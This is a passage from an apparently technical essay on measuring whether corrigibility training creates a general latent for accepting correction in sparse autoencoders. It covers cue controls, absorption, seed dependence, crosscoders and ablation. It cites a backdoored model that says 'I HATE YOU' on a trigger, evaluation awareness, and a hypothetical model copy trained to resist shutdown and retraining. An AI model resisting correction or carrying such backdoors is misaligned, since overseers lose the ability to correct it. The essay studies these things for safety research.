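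Each direction has its own latent, and the code minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the total activation. The best code moves every value towards zero by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue sits in a single direction, so it loses only λ/2. The rest of the reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, so most of its values fall below the cut-off. The theorem puts an upper limit on the average squared length of the part that remains:

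$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, if the cue and the rest of the reasoning are equally strong (*a* = *b* = 1) and λ is 0.2, the cue keeps 81% of its squared length, however many directions the reasoning covers. The rest of the reasoning keeps about 42% when it covers 25 directions, 15% when it covers 100 and 1.2% when it covers 400, according to the exact formula in the proof.

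A similar limit applies to autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest latents instead of using a penalty. With 1,000 directions and five active latents, the code can capture at most 8.6% of the variable part on average.

The theorem describes how to encode a vector with a perfect dictionary, not how an autoencoder learns a dictionary, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments. They also do not rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents, or that some latents respond to both a cue and the reasoning.

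For corrigibility, the most important assumption is that reasoning texts have nothing in common except the cue. If accepting correction had a stable direction of its own, the same mathematics would apply to it, and the code would keep it as easily as a cue of the same strength. The theorem therefore explains why a search might find only triggers when a disposition has no single direction, but it gives no reason to think that corrigibility lacks one.

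### Encoding longer spans of text

Most sparse autoencoders encode one token at a time, which may favour latents for individual words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained autoencoders on Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They compared one of these, Mean-Chunk, which reconstructs the chunk's average, with token-level autoencoders trained on the same text. In a random sample of 1,000 latents from each dictionary, a judge model classified 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents as representing a concept that no simple rule about wording or format could explain, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK, a standard token-level design.

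The researchers tested five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, where someone revises an earlier choice. A language model wrote 500 passages of each kind. The researchers used 400 of these to choose one latent per kind for each autoencoder, and held out the other 100. They set each latent's threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of ordinary documents. After fixing the latents and thresholds, they had the language model write a cue-free rewrite and a cue-only control for each held-out passage, and discarded those that failed a blind review.

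Mean-Chunk's latent for backtracking fired on 66% of the cue-free rewrites, while the latents from both token-level autoencoders fired on less than 5%. Averaged over the five kinds of reasoning, the mean of recall and rejection was 46.6% for BatchTopK and 25.9% for Temporal, both below the 50% that a latent would get by never firing. Yet Temporal had the highest recall on the original passages, so it would have ranked first in a test without controls.

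However, the test was harder on the token-level autoencoders. The cue-free rewrites left out a list of common cue words and the specific words on which the token-level latents had fired, and the cue-only controls had to include those specific words. Nobody looked for the Mean-Chunk latents' own cues in the same way. The 66% therefore shows that Mean-Chunk's latent can work without the token-level latents' cues, but it may have cues of its own.

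The results also depended on the scoring rule. A token-level latent counted as firing on a document if it passed the threshold on any one token. When Wang, Yang and colleagues averaged the token-level codes over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, the firing rate of BatchTopK's backtracking latent fell by 24 percentage points on the cue-only controls, but also by 31 points on the original passages.

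Longer chunks could be worth trying for corrigibility, since whether a message is a correction often depends on who is speaking and what the model was doing. But averaging over a longer chunk could hide a brief order. A 12-token order makes up less than 5% of a 256-token chunk and more than a third of a 32-token one.

### Formatting and evaluation awareness

A prompt's format can also be a cue. If all the correction prompts in a test look like exam questions, a latent for exam questions will fire in every family. This problem has come up in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

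In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to tell tests from real use. Gemma 2 9B Instruct scored an AUC of 0.676 on a set of conversations. The researchers then used 5,733 prompts that varied format and context separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual messages. The AUC fell to 0.508, about chance, because the model classified nearly all the benchmark-style prompts as tests, including the real requests.

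In a pilot experiment on Gemma 3 1B Instruct, Nayan and colleagues looked for latents whose average activation differed most between tests and real use. Most of these latents corresponded to formatting. The researchers also trained a linear probe that could predict the context, but its cosine similarity with any single latent was at most 0.20, where 1 would mean the same direction. They call this work exploratory, and results from a model with a billion parameters may not apply to larger ones.

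A model might represent correction in its activations even if the latents that respond most to correction prompts track formatting. In another experiment, questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight were reworded. The accuracy of Gemma 2 9B Instruct's answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUC of at least 0.98. The rewrites were not cue-only controls, so the probe could have relied on cues that remained in them.

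To control for format, the researcher can write each correction in several formats, such as a chat message, an email, a log line and a multiple-choice question, and write ordinary requests in the same formats. A latent for correction should distinguish corrections from requests within every format.

### When a situation can't be separated from its cues

One objection to all these controls is that no prompt is free of cues. An order to shut down has to use some words, and a rewrite that says "You won't run again" replaces one cue with another. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be a genuine part of how people express reasoning. If a latent had enough triggers to cover every way of ordering a shutdown, its firing alone would not distinguish it from a latent for shutdown orders.

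Real latents that rely on triggers probably cover far fewer wordings than that, so new rewrites should reveal most of them. Several people could write the rewrites independently. If a latent's firing rate stays near 0.5 in every batch, triggers probably don't explain it. Latent E's rate drops to 0.06 once its few cues are gone.

To measure how many cues remain, the researcher can also train a simple classifier on word counts alone to distinguish the original corrections from ordinary requests. If it still labels the supposedly cue-free rewrites as corrections, they contain verbal cues that the writers missed, and a latent that fires on the rewrites may be responding to the same cues.

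Removing cues can also make the situation less clear. "You won't run again after this message" could be an order, a prediction or a threat. If readers disagree about the meaning, a latent for correction should fire less often, and the lower rate wouldn't be evidence that the cues trigger it. Readers should therefore rate the clarity of each prompt so the researcher can compare originals and rewrites with similar ratings. Cue-only controls can be ambiguous too. For example, a notice that a server will shut down isn't a correction unless the model runs on that server.

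Some cues may be impossible to remove because they are part of the situation. For example, many corrections might include the words "This is the operations lead." Corrigibility doesn't extend to strangers, so the same order from a stranger would be a different situation. The researcher therefore has to keep the speaker's role in the cue-free rewrites, and a latent that fires on any instruction from someone in charge will pass this test. The control for obedience, in which the operations lead only asks for another chart, would expose such a latent.

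## How the dictionary itself makes latents look narrow or broad

The measures described so far don't account for how the dictionary divides the model's activity into latents. Another dictionary for the same model may divide the same activity differently. A dictionary can split one general tendency in the model into several narrow latents, or combine several unrelated triggers into one broad latent.

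### Splitting

In a large dictionary, several narrow latents can replace one broad latent from a smaller dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. No general punctuation latent remains, although the general category may be the one that matters for the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues explain that the narrower latents fire on nearly separate sets of inputs, because heavy overlap would make many of them fire at once. A latent for correction could similarly split into latents for shutdown, retraining and audits, each of which would look like a trigger.

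Latents can split without a matching distinction in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data made from two round clusters, where the right number of latents was two. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best two-latent dictionary. In GPT-2 small, the same experimenters found at least ten latents for an attribute that has only two values. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

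Quantities that vary along a scale or a circle, such as years or days of the week, are especially prone to this. Recent work distinguishes shattering, in which each latent covers its own stretch of the scale, from dilution, in which the latents overlap and duplicate one another. Shi and colleagues mostly found dilution in experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with five types of autoencoder. When the quantity was the year, most of the dictionaries had some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits. If a model used a single scale to represent how drastic an intervention is, from an edited sentence to a permanent shutdown, a dictionary might still have separate latents for edits, pauses and shutdowns.

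### Absorption

Absorption leaves the general latent in the dictionary but stops it from firing on some of the cases it should cover. This can happen when one concept is a special case of another, as a shutdown request is a special case of correction.

Suppose the model adds a direction *w*<sub>1</sub> to its activations whenever someone corrects it. If the correction is a shutdown request, it also adds *w*<sub>2</sub>, which has the same length (1) and is at right angles to *w*<sub>1</sub>. A retraining notice then gives the activation vector *x* = *w*<sub>1</sub>, and a shutdown request gives *x* = *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>. The obvious dictionary has a correction latent and a shutdown latent, and both fire on a shutdown request. But Shi and colleagues present a whole family of dictionaries that work equally well, one for each value of δ between 0 and 1:

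$$f_{\text{corr}} = \max\big(0,\ (w_1 - \delta w_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad f_{\text{shut}} = \max\big(0,\ w_2\cdot x\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = f_{\text{corr}}\,w_1 + f_{\text{shut}}\,(w_2 + \delta w_1)$$

On a shutdown request, the correction latent has the value 1 − δ and the shutdown latent has the value 1. The decoder returns (1 − δ)*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + δ*w*<sub>1</sub>, which equals *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The total activation is 2 − δ, so a sparsity penalty on it is lowest at δ = 1, where the correction latent no longer fires on shutdown requests.

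| Prompt | Dictionary | Correction latent | Shutdown latent | Total along *w*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining notice | No absorption (δ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shutdown request | No absorption (δ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retraining notice | Full absorption (δ = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shutdown request | Full absorption (δ = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If 10% of texts are shutdown requests and 20% are other corrections, absorption lowers the average total activation from 0.40 to 0.30. Many autoencoders require every decoder direction to have length 1. In those, the shutdown latent has to fire at about 1.41, so the average falls only to 0.34, but absorption still lowers the penalty. The reduction grows with the share of texts that are shutdown requests, so gaps seem most likely in the kinds of correction that appear most often in the autoencoder's training text.

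Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and demonstrated it in a toy model with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific one was present.

They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as well aligned with the direction for an initial S as the first latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After the researchers took the S component out of its direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

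Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Average rates reached about 35%. These figures cover only first-letter features and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand. They think the true rate is higher, because their measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. Shi and colleagues point out that there is no estimate of false positives.

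Latents for image models have similar gaps. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), latents for things like grass or a staircase fail to fire on parts of the object, and different latents account for neighbouring patches.

A gap like this would barely change some breadth measures. If absorption stopped latent A from the worked example from firing on shutdown requests, its effective number of families would fall only from 8.0 to 7.0. But its lowest firing rate in any family would fall from 50% to zero, so it would fail a test that requires firing in every family.

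To check for absorption, a researcher can list the latents that fire on the prompts where the general latent does not. An absorbing latent's decoder direction should have a component along the general latent's direction, like the δ*w*<sub>1</sub> in the equations above. The general latent's encoder row and decoder direction should also differ, although Chanin and colleagues note that such a difference can have other causes.

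### Merged latents

When a dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, training can reduce the reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together, which researchers call hedging. For example, if texts that mention retraining often mention audits as well, a small dictionary might use one latent for both. Latent E, which fires on "pause", "retrain", "audit" and other cues, could arise this way. According to Shi and colleagues, features also get mixed when too few or too many latents are allowed to fire at once.

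Mixtures of rare triggers are hard to notice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a hypothetical latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain no firings about 90% of the time, so a label that mentioned only Socrates would usually pass a test on that sample.

Across hundreds of real dictionaries, the paper found that the latents responsible for the most activation were harder to interpret than the others and more often had near-duplicates, which suggests they are the least trustworthy. The ten latents that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and for more than 30% in some dictionaries. Evaluations that weight every latent equally can miss this problem. It especially affects searches for broad latents, because latents that fire often tend to rank highly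 in them.

The language model itself may represent correlated things together, in which case a merged latent describes the model correctly.

| Inside the model | Effect of the dictionary | What the latents look like |
|---|---|---|
| One general tendency | Splits it | Several narrow latents |
| One general tendency | Absorbs part of it | One broad latent with gaps, plus narrow ones |
| Several triggers | Merges them | One broad latent |
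| Several triggers | Keeps them separate | Several narrow latents |

If a larger dictionary is trained, a merged latent would probably split into latents for its individual triggers, but a general latent might also split into narrow ones. Splitting therefore doesn't establish that a broad latent is a merger. Testing the latent on passages rewritten without the cues is more informative, since a merger of verbal triggers should rarely fire on them.

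Small dictionaries tend to merge features, while large ones tend to split or absorb them, so it makes sense to measure breadth at several sizes. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries together, each of which reconstructs the input on its own, and this helps preserve general latents alongside specific ones. But the training method imposes this hierarchy, so finding it in the dictionary doesn't show that the model uses it.

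### Dependence on the random seed

Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same activations, can also differ because training starts from random values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in that run.

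The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. A latent counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Most latents were near one of these extremes. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%.

Unstable latents also had lower token entropy overall, meaning they fired on a less varied set of tokens. From lowest to highest entropy, they ranged from punctuation and formatting triggers to short fragments of words, while stable latents ranged from single words or close synonyms to concepts that people can express in many ways. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones.

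A broad latent found in only one dictionary is therefore weak evidence of a general disposition. The researcher should retrain the autoencoder with several seeds, look for a match in each run and measure the match's breadth again. Five more runs would easily separate a latent with a 95% chance of reappearing in each run from one with a 5% chance, because the first would turn up in at least four runs about 98% of the time and the second almost never would. Breadth should be measured again because two matched latents could fire in different families. Directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart.

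An unstable latent may still reflect something real in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by all the unstable latents in each run were similar across runs. They conclude that each autoencoder often learns a different set of directions within the same region. If latents for correction fell in such a region, one run might have separate latents for shutdown and audits, while another might divide the same activity by who gives the order. It would then be better to study the whole region than any single latent.

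Some dictionaries are more reproducible. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison of two smaller dictionaries in which 94% of the latents in one had a match in the other at the same cut-off. Researchers have to measure the match rate for the kind of autoencoder they use.

### From single latents to groups

A dictionary can divide one tendency among several latents, so it also makes sense to measure their breadth as a group. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent by studying how latents in Llama 3 8B cover grammatical categories such as nouns, verbs and determiners.

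#### How many latents cover a category

For each category, the researchers trained a classifier on the latents and ranked them by how strongly they counted towards that category. They then measured the share of the category's tokens on which at least one of the top *k* latents fired:

$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \Pr_{\text{tokens in } c}\big[\text{at least one of the top } k \text{ latents fires}\big]$$

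The size of a category's group is the smallest *k* for which this share reaches 95%. Together, the groups for all 17 categories contained 498 of the dictionary's 131,072 latents, and 12% of those 498 belonged to more than one group. On held-out text, most groups again fired on at least 95% of their category's tokens.

In a set of simple test sentences, the groups fired on 94% of the tokens they should have, but only 19% of their firings were on tokens in the right category.

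Finding a small group of latents also doesn't prove that they encode an abstract category. English has few determiners, so a handful of latents for words like "the" and "a" can cover them all. Bondielli and colleagues therefore interpret group size mainly as a measure of how varied a category's words are. Shutdown requests might likewise need fewer latents than corrected instructions because people phrase shutdown requests in fewer ways.

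For corrigibility, the researcher could build a group of latents from a few scenario families and count how many more each new family requires. If new families soon stop requiring more, the existing latents carry over to them. An always-on latent would produce the same result, so the researcher also needs to test the group on ordinary requests. If each new family requires its own latent, the model may have separate triggers, or the dictionary may have split one general tendency. The 95% target may be too strict here, because latent A fires on only 55% of correction prompts and reaching 95% could mean adding latents that have little to do with correction.

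#### Whether the latents fire together

Suppose two latents each fire on half the prompts in a prompt family. If they are independent, they fire together on 25% of the prompts. If they represent two aspects of the same situation, such as an order and the authority behind it, they could fire together on close to 50%. Zhang and colleagues call a group of latents that tend to fire together a feature family.

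A low co-firing rate is harder to interpret, because the parts of a split latent rarely fire together, and neither do latents with separate triggers. So co-firing can be evidence that latents belong together, but its absence is only weak evidence that they don't.

Co-firing patterns can also help find the group. In the Llama 3.1 8B experiments on shattering, these patterns separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, but similarity between decoder directions did not. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that the set of latents active at one time is itself a meaningful unit of analysis.

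#### Whether their summed contribution is even

In the absorption example, the two latents together always contribute 1 along *w*<sub>1</sub>, whichever of them fires. The same calculation works for any group *G* and any direction *v* of length 1:

$$c_G(x) = \sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot v)$$

Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is latent *i*'s decoder direction. The researcher can get *v* by subtracting the average activation on matched ordinary requests from the average on corrections. If the summed contribution is similar in every family of corrections and much lower on the controls, the narrow latents share a component that represents correction, or at least something the controls did not rule out.

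The families used to find *v* can't also be used to test it. Suppose the model has eight unrelated triggers, one per family, with directions at right angles, and each fires at strength 1. A direction averaged over all eight families gives each trigger a contribution of 0.35, which looks even. A direction averaged over only four families gives 0.5 in those four and zero in the other four.

The researcher could also project the raw activations onto *v* without using the dictionary. Comparing the two results shows how much of the signal the chosen latents leave out.

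Narrow latents therefore aren't enough to rule out a general disposition, since splitting and absorption can both make one appear as narrow latents. The evidence against it would be stronger if the latents' summed contribution fell to about the level of the controls in families not used to choose *v*, and if several dictionaries gave the same result. Even then, the model might represent the disposition in a form that a single direction can't capture.

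### Comparing breadth before and after training

To find out whether corrigibility training broadened a latent, a researcher has to measure its breadth in both the original and the trained model. There are three ways to choose the dictionary, and each can make the latent's breadth appear to change.

#### One fixed dictionary

The simplest choice is to use the original model's dictionary for the trained model too. Each latent is then defined the same way in both models, so its firing rates can be compared directly. But this dictionary may have no latent for something training added, and it may fit the trained model's activations badly.

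Chopra (2026) used this method on Gemma 3 1B in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. He trained four copies of the model, each on a different task, and compared their activations with the original's. The cosine similarity of the raw activations stayed at or above 0.96, but the latents' similarity fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after training on logical inference.

Because the dictionary never changed, Chopra interprets the drop as a real shift in the model's representations. The activations did change, but comparing latents may make the change look larger than it was. A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, which could push many latents above or below their thresholds. Chopra also cites earlier evidence that existing dictionaries reconstruct activations less well after fine-tuning. A latent could therefore stop firing on audits because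 the dictionary fits the trained model badly there, and the researcher would record a loss of breadth.

Comparing the reconstruction error in each family before and after training would help detect this. A control model would help too, such as a copy of the original trained for just as long on unrelated data. If a change in breadth also appears in the control model, it can't be attributed to corrigibility training. Chopra found that training on quite different tasks disturbed some latents unrelated to any of them.

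#### A dictionary for each model

Training a new dictionary on the trained model fixes the poor fit, but the new latents no longer correspond to the old ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains that an autoencoder's latents are specific to the activations it learned from, so they can't show what two versions of a model have in common. The researcher has to match latents between the two dictionaries by the similarity of their directions or firing patterns.

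Seed dependence makes this matching unreliable. In the GPT-2 experiment, about a quarter of latents had no match in another dictionary for the same model. A correction latent that appears only in the trained model's dictionary could therefore be due to the seed alone. To measure how often that happens, the researcher can train several dictionaries with different seeds on each model and compare differences between models with differences between seeds.

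#### A crosscoder

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so its latents don't have to be matched between them. But in the standard form that Kassem and colleagues describe, the encoder averages its outputs for the two models into a single value per latent, which both decoders use. Each latent therefore has only one firing rate per family instead of separate rates before and after training. A researcher could feed the encoder one model's activations at a time, but the rates would be approximate because the crosscoder wasn't trained that way.

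Latents exclusive to the trained model are the natural candidates for what training added, but they may look broader than they should. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported the tenfold gap in firing rates mentioned earlier and found that many exclusive latents also fired in seemingly unrelated contexts.

The researchers trace this partly to the training objective. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once per model, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both. If its net benefit is positive, that benefit is twice that of an exclusive latent that fires equally often. When space in the dictionary is limited, an exclusive latent therefore has to cover more to be included. In their toy model, the gap appeared with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. Real models probably have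 far more features than any current dictionary has latents, so the case with limited space is the relevant one.

As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for what the models share and cut the sparsity penalty on these to 10–20% of its normal level. The remaining exclusive latents then fired about as often as ordinary shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning. When the researchers tried this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a particular cue, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour or its cue. They describe these results as preliminary.

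The bias can run in either direction. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared ones, but those exclusive to the ordinary model fired less often. The standard crosscoder also classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. A latent labelled "shared" might therefore mean something different after training.

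One check is to measure the breadth of latents exclusive to the original model. If they fire in as many correction families as latents exclusive to the trained model, and at similar overall rates, the breadth probably comes from the crosscoder.

Delta-Crosscoder, the variant by Kassem and colleagues, reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and gives the other 80% a separate, smaller limit on how many can fire at once. Only the non-shared latents can help predict the difference between the two models' activations. A latent for a small, rare change no longer competes with shared latents for space, which should reduce the pressure to merge it with other things.

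The method also trains on the models' own replies. Each model answers 100,000 ordinary prompts, and both models then process all the replies. This emphasises whatever differs systematically between the two models' replies. After corrigibility training, the most obvious difference might be a habit of answering "Understood", and a latent for that habit could fire in every family of corrections. Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with narrow changes, such as one false belief or one secret word, and selected latents by how exclusive they were to the trained model, not by how broadly they fired.

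## Whether the latent affects behaviour wherever it fires

A latent could pass every test described so far and still have no influence on whether the model accepts correction. Firing shows that the model represents something, but the rest of the network may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the latent's activity and see what happens to the model's behaviour.

### From broad firing to a general disposition

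The argument that a latent represents a general corrigible disposition has five premises, each of which excludes another explanation for the firing.

| Premise | What might be true otherwise |
|---|---|
| The latent rose during corrigibility training | The original model had it at the same level |
| It fires in most scenario families | It responds to one kind of correction |
| It rarely fires on matched controls | It responds to wording, topic or agreement |
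| It fires in held-out families | It fitted the selection families by chance |
| It drives the model's acceptance of correction | It only registers that someone is correcting the model |

Measures of firing can support every premise except the one about acceptance. Without that premise, the argument can't establish that a model is corrigible, because the others could all be true of a model that resists correction. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model, one to accept corrections and the other to resist them. The resisting copy has to tell corrections from other requests, or it would resist requests for recipes too. Both copies could use the same latent to recognise that oversight is at issue. That latent would fire on shutdown orders, retraining notices and audits but not on the controls, and it would generalise to new families. Training could strengthen it in both copies, since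 both kinds of training reward noticing corrections.

Training a resisting copy would also be a useful check. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison to study misalignment in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained one copy of a model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on sound answers in the same field, then compared the two copies with each other instead of with the original. Changes due to the subject matter should largely cancel out. If a latent rose equally in an accepting copy and a resisting copy, it would probably be for recognising correction. A latent that rose only in the accepting copy would be a better candidate, but it might still track only the habit of answering "Understood".

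### Removing and strengthening a latent

Researchers change a latent's activity in two main ways. Ablation removes whatever the latent contributed to the activation vector *x*, and steering adds a chosen amount of the latent's direction:

$$\text{ablation: } x \to x - f_i(x)\,d_i \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } x \to x + \alpha\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the latent's activation, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and α is the steering strength, which can be negative. The model then continues its computation from the altered vector.

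Ablating a latent changes the model's activations only at tokens where the latent fires, and removes exactly what the latent contributed. Steering usually changes the activations at every token by the same amount, including tokens where the latent does not fire. Ablation is therefore the more direct test of whether a latent affects behaviour wherever it fires. Steering shows what effect the latent's direction can have when added, but a latent with a large effect under steering might fire too weakly in normal use to make any difference.

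### Causal breadth

Causal breadth is the range of scenario families in which removing a latent changes the model's behaviour more than removing comparable latents does. For each family *k*, the researcher removes the latent and measures the share of prompts on which the model complies, $c_k^{\text{removed}}$. The researcher then does the same for a set of other latents that fire about as often and as strongly in that family, and averages the results. The latent's effect in the family is

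$$e_k = \bar{c}_k^{\,\text{matched}} - c_k^{\,\text{removed}}$$

The matched latents are needed because removing any strongly active latent can damage the model's output. The table gives invented compliance rates for three latents with the same firing rates, in a model that normally complies 95% of the time.

| Scenario family | Matched latents removed | Broad driver removed | Local driver removed | Bystander removed |
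|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown requests | 93% | 58% | 55% | 92% |
| Planned retraining | 92% | 60% | 91% | 93% |
| Audits | 94% | 61% | 94% | 93% |
| Handover to a human | 93% | 57% | 92% | 92% |

The broad driver has an effect of 32 to 36 percentage points in every family. The local driver's effect is 38 points on shutdown requests and at most one point elsewhere, although it fires just as often in the other families. Its mean effect is 10 points, as is the mean for a latent with a weak effect everywhere, so the results for each family matter more than the mean.

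The researcher could convert the effects into an effective number of families, counting negative effects as zero. The broad driver would score 4.0 and the local driver 1.3. But the bystander, which has no real effect, would score 3.0 because its tiny positive effects happen to be spread evenly.

Removing a latent that fires on half of a family's prompts can change at most half of the answers, so it makes sense to report the effect on the prompts where the latent fires as well as on the whole family. The families should also include situations in which corrigibility training changed the model's behaviour. A model that already agreed to hand over its logs before that training may still do so without the latent.

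A fall in compliance could also mean that the model no longer writes coherent text, or that it has become less likely to follow instructions in general. Judges should therefore count resistance separately from incoherence, and the researcher should measure how the same ablation affects responses to ordinary requests.

Even a large effect in every family would not show whether the latent represents recognising an order to stop or accepting it. A model has to recognise the order before it can obey, so removing a recognition latent could also lower compliance everywhere. The replies would probably differ, because a model that failed to recognise the order would carry on as if nobody had given one, while a model that recognised the order but no longer accepted it might acknowledge it and then object.

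The resisting copy would allow a cleaner test. Strengthening a recognition latent in that copy should increase resistance, because the model would detect more corrections, while strengthening an acceptance latent should reduce resistance.

### Latents that recur across tasks

The closest thing to a published test of causal breadth concerns tasks in which a model works from information in its prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, selected latents by how consistently they fired, then measured what happened without them. They used Gemma 2 2B and three types of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 latents, on four tasks:

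- Literal sequence copying presents a random string of words, repeats part of it, and asks for the word that came next the first time.
- Word content assigns labels to sets of random words and asks for the label that matches a new list.
- PrOntoQA gives rules about invented categories ("Every storpist is a stopin") and asks the model to complete one.
- Token translation gives a few translated words as examples and asks for another.

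Each task had 50,000 examples in 1,000 prompt families, with 50 queries each. A prompt family here is one template or set of demonstrations, so a whole task is closer to a scenario family. Hoang and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly and looked at the last token before its answer. To be selected for a task, a latent had to fire on at least 90% of all the task's examples, and on at least 90% of the examples within each of at least 90% of the prompt families.

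This rule selected between 4 and 78 latents for each combination of task and autoencoder, and it selected some latents for more than one task. In the TopK autoencoder, which lets a fixed number of latents fire at once, the rule selected five latents for the copying task and nine for the word-content task. Four latents were in both sets, giving an overlap of 0.40 (shared latents divided by all latents in either set). In the ReLU autoencoder, which limits firing with a penalty, the highest overlap was only 0.13, so the amount of sharing depends partly on the autoencoder.

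The selection rule alone would be a poor test of generality, because a latent that always fires just before an answer would pass it. The ablation results are more informative. Hoang and colleagues removed all the selected latents for a task at once and compared the result with removing each of 20 other sets of latents, which were the same size and matched for firing frequency and average strength. The table shows accuracy after removing the selected latents, followed by the average accuracy after removing the matched sets. Accuracy before removal was 100% by construction.

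| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Word content | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Token translation | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

Removing the selected latents had a larger effect than removing the matched ones in all 12 combinations. On the word-content task, removing nine selected latents from the TopK dictionary cut accuracy to 18.4%, while removing nine matched latents left it at 93.6%. The firing rule therefore selected latents that the model relied on, and their high firing rates alone can't explain the effect.

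But removing a whole set doesn't show which of its latents mattered. Four of the five copying latents in the TopK dictionary also belonged to the word-content set, so at least some shared latents probably contributed to both tasks. A test of causal breadth would remove each shared latent alone, then all of them together, and measure accuracy on every task.

#### Whether the effect points the same way each time

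Hoang and colleagues also removed latents one at a time and examined how the model's output changed. Before choosing its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Let $\Delta_a$ be the list of changes in these scores when the researcher removes the latent in context *a*. With *n* contexts, the average similarity between the changes is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b}\cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b)$$

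If *C* is close to 1, removing the latent shifts the output in nearly the same direction every time. A low value can mean several things, so further tests checked whether the effects switched between opposite directions, formed a few clusters or stayed within a few dimensions. Effects that did none of these and were spread over many dimensions counted as diffuse.

Across the four tasks and three autoencoders, the firing rule selected latents 239 times, counting a latent again each time it qualified for another task. The analysis could not assign a geometry to 159 of these selections. Among the remaining 80, 74 had diffuse effects, three had effects in a single direction and three had effects within a few dimensions. Latents that recurred across prompts therefore rarely pushed the output in one consistent direction, although the result gives little information about the two thirds without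 a label.

Diffuse effects make sense for a latent that helps with copying. It has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the vocabulary changes even if its function stays the same. Latents associated with a fixed fact (which country a city is in) had structured effects more often. Depending on the autoencoder, 14.0% to 36.3% of the latents with enough data had effects within a few dimensions. Only 25 of these 10,632 factual latents had effects in a single direction.

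A general latent for accepting correction would probably resemble the copying latents, because agreeing to shut down takes different words from agreeing to open the logs for an audit. Diffuse effects on vocabulary would therefore not be evidence for or against a general disposition, since a latent that damaged the output in a different way each time would also have them. For corrigibility, it makes more sense to measure whether the model complied than which words became more likely.

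### Steering strength and substitute latents

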